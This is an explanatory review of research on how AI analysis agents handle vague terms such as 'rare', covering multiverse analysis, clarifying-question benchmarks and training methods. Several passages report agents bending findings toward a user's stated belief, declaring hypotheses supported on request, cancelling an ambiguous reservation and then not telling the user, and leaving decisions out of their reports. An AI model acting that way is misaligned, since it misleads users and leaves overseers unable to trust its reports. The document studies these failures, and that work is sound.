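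Bertran and colleagues also gave agents one human team's written method from the referee study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original result, so in that case, at least, the choices the team had left out of its description made little difference.

### Changing the measure or changing the statistics

Analysts choose both what a word means in the data and how to calculate with the resulting numbers. *When AI Analysts Disagree* separates these two kinds of choice in its stock-market experiment with 150 agents. One question was whether trading *volume* in a large American fund had grown. Agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of 6.1 percent a year, while agents that counted shares found a decline of 4.6 percent. Both answers are correct because fewer shares changed hands, but each one cost more.

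That choice accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the agents' estimates for volume. The middle half of the estimates covered a range of 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that had chosen the same measure, the range was at most a quarter of a point. For the *quoted spread*, the gap between the prices at which traders offer to buy and sell, the agents all measured the same thing. They differed mainly in the statistical choice of whether to take logarithms, and the middle half of their estimates covered only 0.4 points.

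A choice that a programmer might see as a technical detail can change what a number means. To measure market *efficiency*, some agents used autocorrelation, which shows how well one price movement predicts the next. Autocorrelation can be negative, and an agent can either keep the minus sign or use only the size. A move from −0.2 to −0.1 is a rise if the agent keeps the sign and a fall if it uses only the size. The typical estimate was a rise of 1.6 percent a year under one treatment and a fall of 0.6 percent under the other.

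The choice of measure also depended on the model. Every agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 measured efficiency with a variance ratio, while 87 percent of those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used autocorrelation. Of 35 OpenAI Codex agents given the same task, 34 measured volume by counting shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. Two people who ask different assistants whether volume has grown may therefore get opposite answers without learning that the word has two meanings.

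Asking several agents to agree does not solve this. Written reviews from other AI agents left the spread almost unchanged. After each agent then saw the five highest-rated reports, 87 percent of the agents using dollars switched to shares, and 68 percent of those using shares switched to dollars. Dell and Rambachan warn that even when different models do agree, it may be because they share training data and designs rather than because they have understood the concept as the researcher intends.

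### Whether the user's beliefs affect the result

A manager who believes fraud is rising may mention this when asking an assistant whether unusual payments have become more common. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether a stated belief is enough to change an agent's answer. They used four disputed questions: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight.

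For each question, twenty agents received one belief and twenty the opposing one. All 160 agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and were told to analyse the data rigorously. None were told to favour a result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred as its main finding.

On all four questions, the agents' findings tended to match their assigned beliefs. For immigration, Miao and colleagues could compare the agents with 42 human teams that had studied the same survey data. The effect estimates of anti-immigration and pro-immigration researchers differed by 2.8 percentage points on average, and those of the agents by 2.0, or 72 percent of the human gap. Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship with welfare support. The agents' estimates still differed by 0.8 points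 in the direction of their beliefs.

The researchers logged every model the agents tried, so they could see how the gap arose. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. Their results diverged as each agent used earlier results to decide what to try next, and choosing one final model widened the gap. The most influential decision was how to measure *immigration*. Using the number of immigrants living in a country cut the odds of a positive effect to about a ninth, while using the number arriving raised them about fivefold. Pro-immigration agents were more likely to use arrivals.

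Miao and colleagues then fixed both measures in advance, as Bertran and colleagues had done, and found a similar gap. Agents that cannot choose the definition can evidently still reach a preferred answer through the remaining statistical choices.

Reviewers saw only the final analyses and passed most of them. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160, and the results above come from those 137. Three human experts reviewed a sample of 40, and 31 of these got a pass from at least two of the experts. A reader who sees only one sound analysis cannot tell that the agent picked it from a hundred.

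Alizadeh and colleagues got a different result with newer AI models. They told Claude Code and Codex agents to believe that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, and the average estimates hardly moved. Differences in study design may explain some of the gap. Miao and colleagues reminded each agent of its perspective before every round and made it pick one statistical model, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates an agent produced. An agent that builds a page or a report for a user also has to pick one approach.

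Alizadeh and colleagues did find a large effect on Claude Code when they told the agents to select results that fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, while Codex went only from 3 runs to 5. Claude Code's estimates were nearly the same as before, but it had often not written down in advance what would count as *support*, so the vague word that changed the answer was in its conclusion.

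### Running every reasonable definition

Analysts can find out how much a choice matters by listing the defensible options, running the analysis with each and reporting how far the results differ. This is called multiverse analysis. Suppose the birdwatcher made 60 of her 120 outings in each half of the year and wants to know whether she sees rare birds more often in winter or summer. The table shows her sightings under each of the four earlier rules, with invented figures for the seasons.

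| Rule for *rare* | Winter | Summer | More often in |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5 individuals in the log | 2 | 3 | Summer |
| Seen on under 5% of outings | 3 | 3 | Neither |
| On under 5% of regional checklists | 3 | 1 | Winter |
| On the UK Red List | 46 | 50 | Summer |

The difference between winter and summer runs from −4 to +2, so her question has no answer until she decides what she means by *rare*. Most of these counts are also so small that one more outing could change the result, and a multiverse analysis does not measure that uncertainty. A full analysis would also vary the cutoffs and the comparison group. With four quantities, three cutoffs and two comparison groups, it would cover 24 definitions.

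One odd definition can have too much influence on a range of results, so analysts often report the share of definitions that lead to the same conclusion. *When AI Analysts Disagree* reports a similar share for ten published studies, using agents to list and run the alternative analyses. Depending on the study, 22 to 100 percent of the acceptable analyses gave a main effect in the same direction as the published one. In one study, the published conclusion, including its statistical significance, held in 58 percent of the analyses that used the original definition of the outcome and in 2 percent of those that used an alternative.

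Miao and colleagues propose a number for how unusual a reported result is among the possible analyses, which they call the m-value. If *t* is the reported result and *T* is the result of an acceptable analysis drawn at random, then

*m* = 2 × min{ Pr(*T* ≤ *t*), Pr(*T* ≥ *t*) }.

If only 15 of 1,000 acceptable analyses give a result as high as the reported one, *m* is 2 × 0.015 = 0.03. Miao and colleagues calculated *m* for 897 analyses by the human immigration researchers, using 4,392 agent analyses as the reference. If the human results had been typical of the reference set, 5 percent would have had an *m* below 0.05, but 13.5 percent did, including 40 percent of the statistically significant results. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of selective reporting, though the human researchers might also have had good reasons to use methods that the agents seldom tried.

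All these figures depend on who decides which definitions are defensible. Traditionally the researcher decides, usually by listing the definitions before the analysis, as *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) notes. Someone can make a result look stable by leaving out awkward alternatives, or discredit it by adding poor ones. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or badly justified ones, can hide a real effect, and that there is no single correct set of alternatives.

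Having reviewers decide which analyses are reasonable helps only to a degree. Miao and colleagues asked human experts whether a competent researcher could defend each analysis as one reasonable way to answer the question. The experts agreed only modestly, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, one agent proposed 1,857 options for the ten studies, and a second agent judged 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. For three of the studies, the options it rejected included the main choice made in the published paper. A list of options can also miss some decisions. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work did not fit their prepared categories.

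The birdwatcher has an easier task because she decides what her page is for. If she wants to know about birds she seldom sees, she can drop the Red List rule, which is about conservation. Averaging it with the other rules would produce a score that measures neither how seldom she sees a bird nor its conservation status.

### When a software update changes the definition

An unstated choice can also change over time. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied prompts that developers write once and then use for many customers. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. One was that a travel adviser should remind people about visas. They then wrote prompts that stated some requirements and omitted others, and checked whether the models still met the omitted ones.

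In 41.1 percent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. That share was highest for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, at 70.7 percent. It was 22.9 percent for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning about the weather. A developer who tests a few examples could easily miss the situations where the model fails and conclude that it understands what is wanted.

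After a model update, compliance fell by more than 20 percentage points for 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, nearly double the figure for stated ones. With the same developer prompt, GPT-4o's answers became 48 percent less likely to be easy to skim between its May and August 2024 versions. When the prompt was reworded, how often a model met a requirement varied more than twice as much for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

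Stating every requirement did not fully solve the problem. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 met a requirement 98.7 percent of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but GPT-4o did so only 85.0 percent of the time when there were nineteen. Current models probably handle long lists better than these older ones. The study did not test cutoffs for vague words, but an unstated cutoff leaves the model the same kind of gap to fill.

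How much such changes affect the birdwatcher depends on how her page works. If the one-percent rule is in the code, a new model will not alter it, though an agent might change it while rewriting the page to add a map. If the page instead asks a model to judge each sighting, the provider can replace that model overnight, and different birds may turn yellow even though her log and request are the same.

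## How often models choose without saying so, and why

If the assistant always told the birdwatcher which definition it was using, she could tell when her page's definition had changed. A silent choice is a decision that affects the result but that the assistant does not report to the user. It can stay hidden for three reasons. The assistant may write `share < 0.01` without recognizing that *rare* can be measured in other ways. In its working notes, it may compare her log with the regional checklists and choose the log, then leave this out of its reply. Or it may mention the cutoff only in a comment in a code file she never opens.

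Making an assistant write down its assumptions helps only with the choices it has noticed. *Solver Agent* (2026) describes an AI system for theoretical physics that must record its reading of a problem, its definitions and its conventions before it derives anything. The paper acknowledges that the system may still make a choice without recognizing it. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) instead has a model search the finished code and list the assumptions behind it.

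People may also be unable to find or follow a record of the choices. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that agents used to verify an operating system kept making assumptions about the goal and its constraints. Nobody could review all the assumptions, especially when one agent coordinated many others. Restarting with a fresh agent and a short status document often exposed an assumption that had been blocking the work. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants saw an explanation beside each step an agent took. Four still could not see the logic behind the computed values, and one noted that the agent never explained why it had picked one option over others.

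### Recognizing an ambiguous question and answering it anyway

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) measured how often models can recognize an ambiguity but don't mention it. The study used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection based on real search queries. Human annotators had marked 575 of the 1,000 as ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Ten models answered the questions and, in a separate test, judged whether each one was ambiguous. The table shows results for five of them.

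| Model | Ambiguous questions it judged ambiguous | Clear questions it judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

Seven of the ten models answered more than 95 percent of the ambiguous questions. Claude Haiku asked for clarification most often.

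The gap between judging and asking is real, but the middle column suggests that it overstates how well the models recognized ambiguity. GPT-4o called most of the clear queries ambiguous too, so some of its apparent recognition was just a tendency to say "ambiguous" when someone raised the possibility. If it had asked the user every time, most of its clarifying questions about the clear queries would have been a nuisance. The study also counted replies such as "in the 1982 film, it was Aileen Quinn" as direct answers, although they tell the user which version the model chose.

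Su and Cardie repeated both tests with relevant Wikipedia passages added to each question. The passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46 to 55 percent, but no model asked more often. Claude Haiku's rate of asking fell from 4.9 to 2.4 percent, and GPT-4o's fell to zero. GPT-4o also judged fewer of the ambiguous questions to be ambiguous, 62.4 percent instead of 80.3, though four of the ten models judged more of them ambiguous. Su and Cardie suggest that models take the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. An agent with the bird log open is in a similar position, because it can easily calculate a share from the log but can't tell from it what the birdwatcher meant.

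When the models recognized an ambiguity, they identified scope as the cause less often than people did. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" is ambiguous in scope because the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle. The choice between this log and the whole region is much the same, so models may tend to overlook comparison groups.

### Whether newer models speak up more

The models in that study are old. The two Claude models are listed as version 3.5 in its text but 4.5 in one of its tables. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including two versions each of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, along with GLM-5.3. They took 48 computer tasks and blurred or removed part of the goal, the context or the constraints. They ran each model in four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with information and runs its tools. Agents asked the user something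 in 8.5 to 10.7 percent of underspecified runs in three of the harnesses, and in 26.6 percent in the fourth, NullClaw. The rates varied more between harnesses than between models.

When the researchers removed a constraint altogether, agents completed 77.5 percent of the runs and broke the missing constraint in every run they completed. These violations are partly due to the test's design, since an agent can hardly obey a rule nobody mentioned. But a user who sees a finished task has no sign that anything is wrong.

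Other tests of recent models also found large differences in how often they ask clarifying questions. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 asked questions that looked useful, such as whether "Q1" meant the financial or the calendar quarter, yet it succeeded in only 3 percent of sessions, compared with Claude's 11 percent. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), nearly all models asked fewer questions than the programming task required. Letting them reason at length first did not make them ask more. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more than most, but many of its questions missed the important ambiguities.

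*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the newest models. In one of its 16 tasks, a user asks an agent to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations match. The researchers varied what the agent's search returned and recorded how often the agent went ahead. They tested 36 earlier agents and three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

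| What the search returned | Earlier agents went ahead | Newer models went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |
| One match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One match and a note that there may be others | 79% | 3–14% |
| One match and nothing else | 79% | 93–100% |

Most of the earlier agents could report the count when the researchers asked about it separately, and many cited it in their reasoning before going ahead. The researchers also made the action reversible for 13 earlier agents, so that an agent could cancel first and mention the doubt afterwards. Twelve of them went ahead despite the count, and 11 of those 12 told the user in at most half of the runs where they did so.

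The newer models mostly no longer ignore ambiguity when a tool's output flags it, but they still go ahead when nothing signals a second match. A vague word is more like the unflagged case, because the birdwatcher's log has no field warning that *rare* can also mean rare in the region. A model could know this from its training, but Zhao and colleagues tested duplicate records rather than word meanings, so their results may not apply to vague words.

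### Comparing the code with the report

Counting how often assistants ask clarifying questions misses those that don't ask but do explain what they did. *ForkSCOPE* measures how well analysts explain their choices by comparing their code with their written reports. It covers the question about football referees and red cards, using 204 analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents from Bertran and colleagues' experiment and 19 by the human teams in the original study that had deposited a script.

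To compare the code with the report, a model first assigns every line of code either to a decision, such as dropping players who have no skin-tone rating, or to routine work, such as loading a file. It then splits the report into separate claims and links each decision to any claims that describe it. A decision with no linked claim counts as silent. The analyses contained 3,946 decisions, or about 18 each. Around 7 to 9 percent were silent, or between one and two per analysis.

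The researchers also checked how much a reader could learn from the report without the code:

| Measure | AI reports | Human reports |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of the decisions in the code that the report alone reveals | about 0.64 | about 0.53 |
| Agreement: how often a decision that the report mentions matches the code | 0.921 | 0.847 |

A recall of 0.64 means that the AI reports failed to reveal about 36 percent of the decisions, far more than the 7 to 9 percent that were silent. This is probably because the reports mention many decisions too vaguely to be useful. Suppose a report includes the sentence "we adjusted for player characteristics". The model can use the code to link that sentence to the lines that adjust for height and position, so the decision isn't silent. Someone with only the report cannot tell which characteristics the analyst used. The recall figure is more relevant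 to the birdwatcher because she reads the reply but not the code.

People leave many of their choices unstated too. The human reports disclosed only about half of the decisions in the code, and were less accurate about the ones they mentioned. An assistant that reported every choice would therefore do better than these research teams. But the figures don't prove that AI agents are more open than people. *ForkSCOPE* does not make that comparison, because it includes only 19 human scripts and recovers decisions from them less reliably. The share of choices left unstated is also uncertain. It roughly doubled when the researchers had Claude Sonnet do the reading instead of Claude Opus, and they have not established which model was more accurate.

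Some choices in the 204 AI analyses were much more closely tied than others to the verdict on whether referees are biased. The researchers measured this with Shapley values, which divide credit among several factors. The method of calculating the margin of error scored nearly three times as high as any other choice. This fits the original study, in which two human teams had the same estimate but reached different verdicts because their margins differed. The type of statistical model and the treatment of records with no skin-tone rating ranked next. How an analysis treated players with a medium skin tone, which amounts to deciding what *dark-skinned* means, was also clearly linked to the verdict. The choice of which other factors to adjust for had no clear link.

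These are associations, since the agents picked their own methods. Together, the choices predicted only about 29 percent of the variation in verdicts among analyses the researchers had held back for testing. The scores cover both stated and silent decisions, so they don't show that the silent ones changed any verdicts.

### Why models answer instead of asking

Researchers most often blame a late stage of training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually collect judgments about which of two replies is better and train the model to produce replies like the preferred ones. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) point out in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that raters can judge a complete answer on the spot but can't see what a clarifying question would have led to. They may therefore prefer an answer that assumes too much.

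The evidence for this is suggestive. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write the next message in real conversations as a teacher, a persuader or someone giving emotional support. The human language teachers asked a clarifying question in 3.8 percent of their messages, compared with 0.6 percent for GPT-3.5. The researchers also compared models at different stages of training. They found that training on example conversations did not make models check their understanding more often, and training on preferences made them do it less. The effect was uneven, though. In the emotional-support conversations, one model's follow-up questions fell from 20 to 16 percent of messages after preference training, while its clarifying questions stayed below 1 percent throughout.

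*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this could happen. A user asks for code that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code that also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, which the user didn't ask for. Another reply asks what the user wants. An AI judge scored the first as more helpful, even though its code was wrong. Instructions for human raters may have a similar effect. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human judgments, tell raters to mark down answers that are too short and miss important information. A strict rater could apply that to a reply that only asks a question.

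Tests with a single correct output also penalize asking. When Wu and colleagues scored the same two replies by whether the code worked, both got zero, because one contained faulty code and the other contained none. Huang and colleagues show how much this can matter. Nobody answered the agents' questions in their tests, so an agent that stopped to ask usually left the task unfinished. To estimate what the questions were worth, they recalculated each run's score as

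*J*<sub>clar</sub> = (1 − *C*) × *J* + *C* × *F*

Here *J* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if not, *C* is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if not, and *F* is the average success of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. A run without a question keeps its score, and a run with a question gets the score the agent would probably have earned with full information. For tasks with a missing goal, this adjustment raises the success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 percent. A developer who chose between models by the raw score would therefore favor those that ask less often.

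*InteractComp* (2025) argues that many tests of AI search have encouraged this neglect by assuming that every query is complete. The best of 17 models answered 13.73 percent of its ambiguous queries correctly, compared with 71.50 percent when given the missing information. Models did much better when forced to ask, so they could make use of the answers. Over 15 months, models' search performance improved sevenfold while their ability to resolve ambiguity by asking stagnated. This trend is consistent with developers improving what the tests measure, but it can't establish the cause.

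A model may also be following instructions to finish the job without interrupting the user. This fits the NullClaw results, where the same models asked questions roughly two and a half times as often as in any other harness, but harnesses differ in more than their instructions. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of wording more cleanly by adding a line that told earlier agents to do only what the user's words authorized. When the search returned one match and a count of two, the share of runs in which agents went ahead fell from 54 to 9 percent. With the added line, most agents also acted much less often when there was only one match and no reason to hesitate. Neither experiment tests an instruction to work without stopping on its own, so the evidence for this cause is indirect.

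### Training models to ask

If raters undervalue questions because they see only one reply, developers can instead score a reply by the conversation that follows it. Zhang and colleagues did this with factual questions that have several possible answers. For each answer, they simulated a user who had that answer in mind. Each simulated user replied to the model's clarifying question, and the model then gave a final answer. With *k* users, the score of a question *q* is

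score(*q*) = (1/*k*) × Σ match(*ŷ*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>i</sub>)

where *y*<sub>i</sub> is the answer user *i* wanted, *ŷ*<sub>i</sub> is the one the model gave, and match is 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose three users want different answers. A direct reply can satisfy only one of them and scores 1/3, while a question that lets the model satisfy all three scores 1. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins, which discourages needless questions.

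The researchers trained three small models in several ways. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of the wanted answers a model found with the share of its answers that were right.

| Behaviour and training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Same, plus preferences based on the question alone | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
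| Same, plus preferences based on the later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the scoring looked ahead, which added 4 to 6 points. This is also the best evidence that judging replies in isolation is part of the problem. For Llama 3, judging them that way left the model slightly worse than example questions alone did.

A model that always asks would soon become tiresome, so the researchers also trained versions that could choose whether to ask. The Llama 3 version asked 57 percent of the time and scored 29.1. These versions were not good at telling when a question was ambiguous. The Llama 2 version agreed with human labels 53.7 percent of the time, barely better than the 52.1 percent it would have reached by asking just as often but at random.

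Wu and colleagues extended the idea to longer conversations. Their method gives a reply *m* the average value of the conversations that could follow it:

reward(*m*) = E[*R*(conversation so far, *m*, simulated continuation)]

The value *R* adds task success to an AI judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, then subtracts a penalty for length. GPT-4o mini simulated the user. The researchers found that looking two exchanges ahead gave a good balance between results and the computation required.

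They applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The share of its code that worked at the end of a conversation rose from 9.3 to 13.0 percent, and its accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 11.0 to 16.5 percent. Instructing the original model to ask questions raised these figures to 11.0 and 12.5 percent. On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 percent, but also on 28 percent of the clear ones, up from 10 percent. In a trial with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time spent by 10.4 percent. One participant complained that it asked for information it already had.

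Later methods try to improve the questions themselves. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which covers software tasks, rewards four properties of a question equally: the request does not already answer it, it is specific to the problem, the user can answer it, and it concerns information that affects whether the task succeeds. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a model that asked a question in response to 85.6 percent of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask in 83.95 percent of all cases. The small models from 2024 did far worse, although they faced a different test.

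The methods of Zhang and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues train models with simulated users who always have a definite answer or goal. The birdwatcher may have no cutoff in mind for *rare*, so a model trained this way could ask her questions she cannot answer.

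## When to ask, when to state the choice and when to proceed

An assistant that never asks about unclear words sometimes builds the wrong thing, but asking about every one wastes the user's time. The assistant can also proceed on its best guess and tell the user what it guessed. One way to choose among these options is to compare their expected losses, meaning the wasted time and mistakes each would cause on average over many similar cases.

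### Three options and what they cost

Let *p* be the probability that the assistant's guess is wrong, and let *L* be the loss if nobody notices the mistake. The expected loss from proceeding silently is then *pL*. The loss from asking is *c*, the time the user spends reading the question, thinking about it and waiting for the work to resume.

If the assistant states its choice, the user spends *s* reading a sentence such as "I treated a species as rare if you saw it on under 5 percent of outings." If the choice is wrong, she notices with probability *q* and spends *r* getting it fixed. If she doesn't notice, she bears the full loss *L*.

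| What the assistant does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Proceeds silently | *pL* |
| States its choice | *s* + *p*(*qr* + (1 − *q*)*L*) |
| Asks first | *c* |

Suppose asking takes 4 minutes, reading a statement takes half a minute, a repair takes 5 minutes, and the user catches 80 percent of the wrong guesses the assistant states. The table applies these invented figures to three choices in the bird log, with all times in minutes.

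| Choice | *p* | *L* | Silent | State | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What *rare* means, for a talk to her bird club | 0.3 | 60 | 18 | 5.3 | 4 |
| What *rare* means, for her own page | 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 2.3 | 4 |
| Which file is "my sightings log" | 0.02 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 4 |

For the talk, asking takes the least time on average because a wrong list would waste an hour of the birdwatcher's time. Stating the choice comes close, at 0.5 + 0.3 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60) = 5.3 minutes, but she would still miss one wrong guess in five. For her own page, a mistake would waste only 10 minutes, so stating the choice takes the least time. Her folder contains only one file of bird sightings, so the assistant is almost certainly right about which file to use. It should proceed without stating that choice, because even half a minute of reading would take more time on average than the occasional mistake.

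With *p* at 0.3, proceeding silently takes the least expected time when a mistake would take less than about 7 minutes to fix, and asking takes the least when it would take more than about 38. Between those thresholds, stating the choice is fastest. The width of that range depends on the user reading and understanding the statement. If she catches only 30 percent of wrong guesses, stating the choice takes 13.6 minutes for the talk and 3.05 for her own page, and proceeding silently becomes slightly faster for the page.

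Timing matters too, because it changes *r*. A wrong definition is easy to correct before the agent has built anything on it, and harder once a map and a yearly summary depend on it. Stating the choice is worthwhile only if

*s* < *pq*(*L* − *r*),

so it gains nothing when the repair costs as much as the undetected mistake. An agent about to start an hour of work would do better to state its definition at the beginning than in the final report.

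### What the formulas leave out

The cost of asking assumes that the answer always settles the matter, but the birdwatcher may misread the question or have no cutoff in mind. Let *a* be the share of wrong guesses that her answer prevents. Asking then costs *c* + (1 − *a*)*pL*. If *a* is one half, asking about the talk costs 4 + 0.5 × 18 = 13 minutes, far more than stating the choice. Asking beats stating in that case only if her answers prevent about 93 percent of the mistakes. (An assistant can also ask and then state what it did with the answer, which gives her a second chance to catch an error.)

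The formulas also treat each choice separately. Each AI analysis of the football data contained about 18 decisions. At 4 minutes per question, asking about all of them would take 72 minutes, and people who face that many questions will probably start answering carelessly. Even reading 18 statements would take 9 minutes, and the one that matters is easier to miss in a long list. But one answer can settle several choices. If the birdwatcher says the page is for spotting birds she seldom sees, the assistant knows both the quantity and the comparison group.

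Sometimes the assistant can look up the definition without asking the user. An accountant's firm may have a written policy on which payments count as unusual, and the birdwatcher may have explained last month what she means by *rare*. Checking requires almost nothing of the user and can lower *p* enough that asking is no longer worthwhile.

Some losses also can't be measured well in minutes. A hospital that ranks patients by the wrong measure loses little time, but the health of the patients it passes over may suffer. An assistant that considered only the user's time would ask too few questions in such cases.

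### Testing whether the choice changes anything

To use the formulas, an assistant needs estimates of *p* and *L*. It can first check whether different readings of the request give different results. For the ten payments, cutoffs of £73 and £80 flag the same three, so asking the user to choose between them would be pointless. In the bird log of 1,200 sightings, using a cutoff of 1.2 percent instead of 1 percent changes the result only if some species has 12, 13 or 14 entries.

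*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to programming requests. A model first lists possible questions, each with two plausible answers, until two rounds in a row produce nothing new. It then discards questions that don't concern what the program must do or that the request already answers.

The method then tests the remaining questions. Suppose one is whether a flock counts as one sighting or as many. The model writes three programs that count a flock once and three that count every bird, and the method runs all six on at least seven sample inputs. It keeps the question if, for some input, at least two programs in each group give the same output and that output differs between the groups. Requiring matching outputs within each group reduces the chance that a bug in one program will look like a difference in meaning. An older method, ClarifyGPT, generates several programs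 from the same request and asks a question when their outputs differ, even though the cause may be a programming error.

After each answer from the user, the model decides whether any remaining question is worth asking. Fang and colleagues tested the method on 419 underspecified tasks and 80 complete ones from ClarifyCodeBench, with a limit of five questions per task. The table gives averages over GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question counts as needed if it matches one on the benchmark's list.

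| Method | Share of its questions that were needed | Share of needed questions it asked |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides for itself | 41.6% | 19.3% |
| A second agent reviews that decision | 33.0% | 23.6% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% |

CONTRA found twice as many of the needed questions as the models did on their own, without asking a larger share of needless ones. It still missed more than 60 percent of the needed questions. The test with rival programs discards some needed questions along with the needless ones, perhaps because the sample inputs don't reveal the difference between the programs. Removing the test for GPT-5-mini raised the share of needed questions that it asked from 34.6 to 38.9 percent, but lowered the share of its questions that were needed from 36.2 to 28.0 percent.

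Better questions improved the finished programs only slightly. GPT-5.5 asked 15.1 percent of the needed questions without CONTRA and 36.7 percent with it, but its share of correct programs rose only from 62.5 to 64.6 percent. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, that share rose from 56.1 to 57.3 percent. A model may fail to follow the answers it receives. It may also have guessed many of them correctly without asking, in which case *p* was low and not asking would have done little harm.

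### Reporting the choices afterwards

The same researchers turned CONTRA into an add-on for Claude Code that doesn't interrupt the work. When the agent finishes, a separate model reviews the request and the changed code, without reading the agent's report, and lists decisions that the request left open. In one demonstration, a developer asked for support for Brotli, a compression format, in a widely used Python package. The agent replied that Brotli was included "when available". The add-on's list showed that Brotli needed version 1.25 of another library, but the package still accepted versions from 1.21.1 onwards, so people with a version older than 1.25 would get no Brotli support.

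Fang and colleagues tried the add-on on 40 small tasks from six Python projects, with Claude Opus 5 as the agent. Of the 262 decisions the add-on collected, 116 appeared only in the separate review and 89 only in the agent's own report. For each decision, a user would need to know what the request left open, what the agent did, and what it could have done instead. The agent's final replies included all three for 2.9 percent of the decisions they reported without the add-on, and for 46.3 percent with it.

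In the demonstration, the review and its tests added $0.23 to the $0.47 cost of the coding, and the list appeared about a minute and a half after the agent finished. Generating such a list is therefore cheap and quick. Fang and colleagues have not yet measured *s* in the formula, the effort it takes developers to read the lists.

### Ambiguity that the model cannot see

A model can ask about a second meaning only if it knows that meaning exists. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *What Is a Clarification?* with the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. The question has two correct answers regardless of who reads it, which they call world ambiguity. But a model that has learned only about the later film can give only one answer, so its model ambiguity is one.

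Tang and colleagues estimate how many answers a model has with a method called CircleClar. The model lists every plausible answer, six times over. For each answer, it writes a more specific question to which that answer would be the only correct one, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film?" It then answers the specific question ten times. The method keeps the original answer if it is the most common reply and comes back at least six times. What the assistant should do depends on how many answers remain:

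| Answers that remain | Action |
|---|---|
| None | Say that it doesn't know |
| One | Answer |
| Two or more | Ask which the user means |

With four candidate answers, the procedure takes 50 calls to the model. In tests on trivia questions with four models, it chose the right action more often overall than the alternative methods did. Giving a model only the rule in the table brought little consistent improvement, so the gain came from listing and checking the answers.

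The method is worse at finding the exact set of answers, especially for requests like the birdwatcher's. On 96 ambiguous database requests, GPT-5.5 found the exact set for 12. On 100 carefully checked trivia questions, it found the exact set for 35, while an older method that the researchers tuned to the data found it for 50. CircleClar helped smaller models more, mainly by removing answers they had made up.

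Those 100 questions exist because the usual test material contains errors. Most of them come from AmbigQA, the collection in which Su and Cardie found that models rarely ask for clarification. Tang and colleagues found that some AmbigQA questions labelled ambiguous have only one answer. For example, the supposed alternative readings of "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" only add an earlier year. So some of the direct answers that looked like a failure to ask may have been reasonable.

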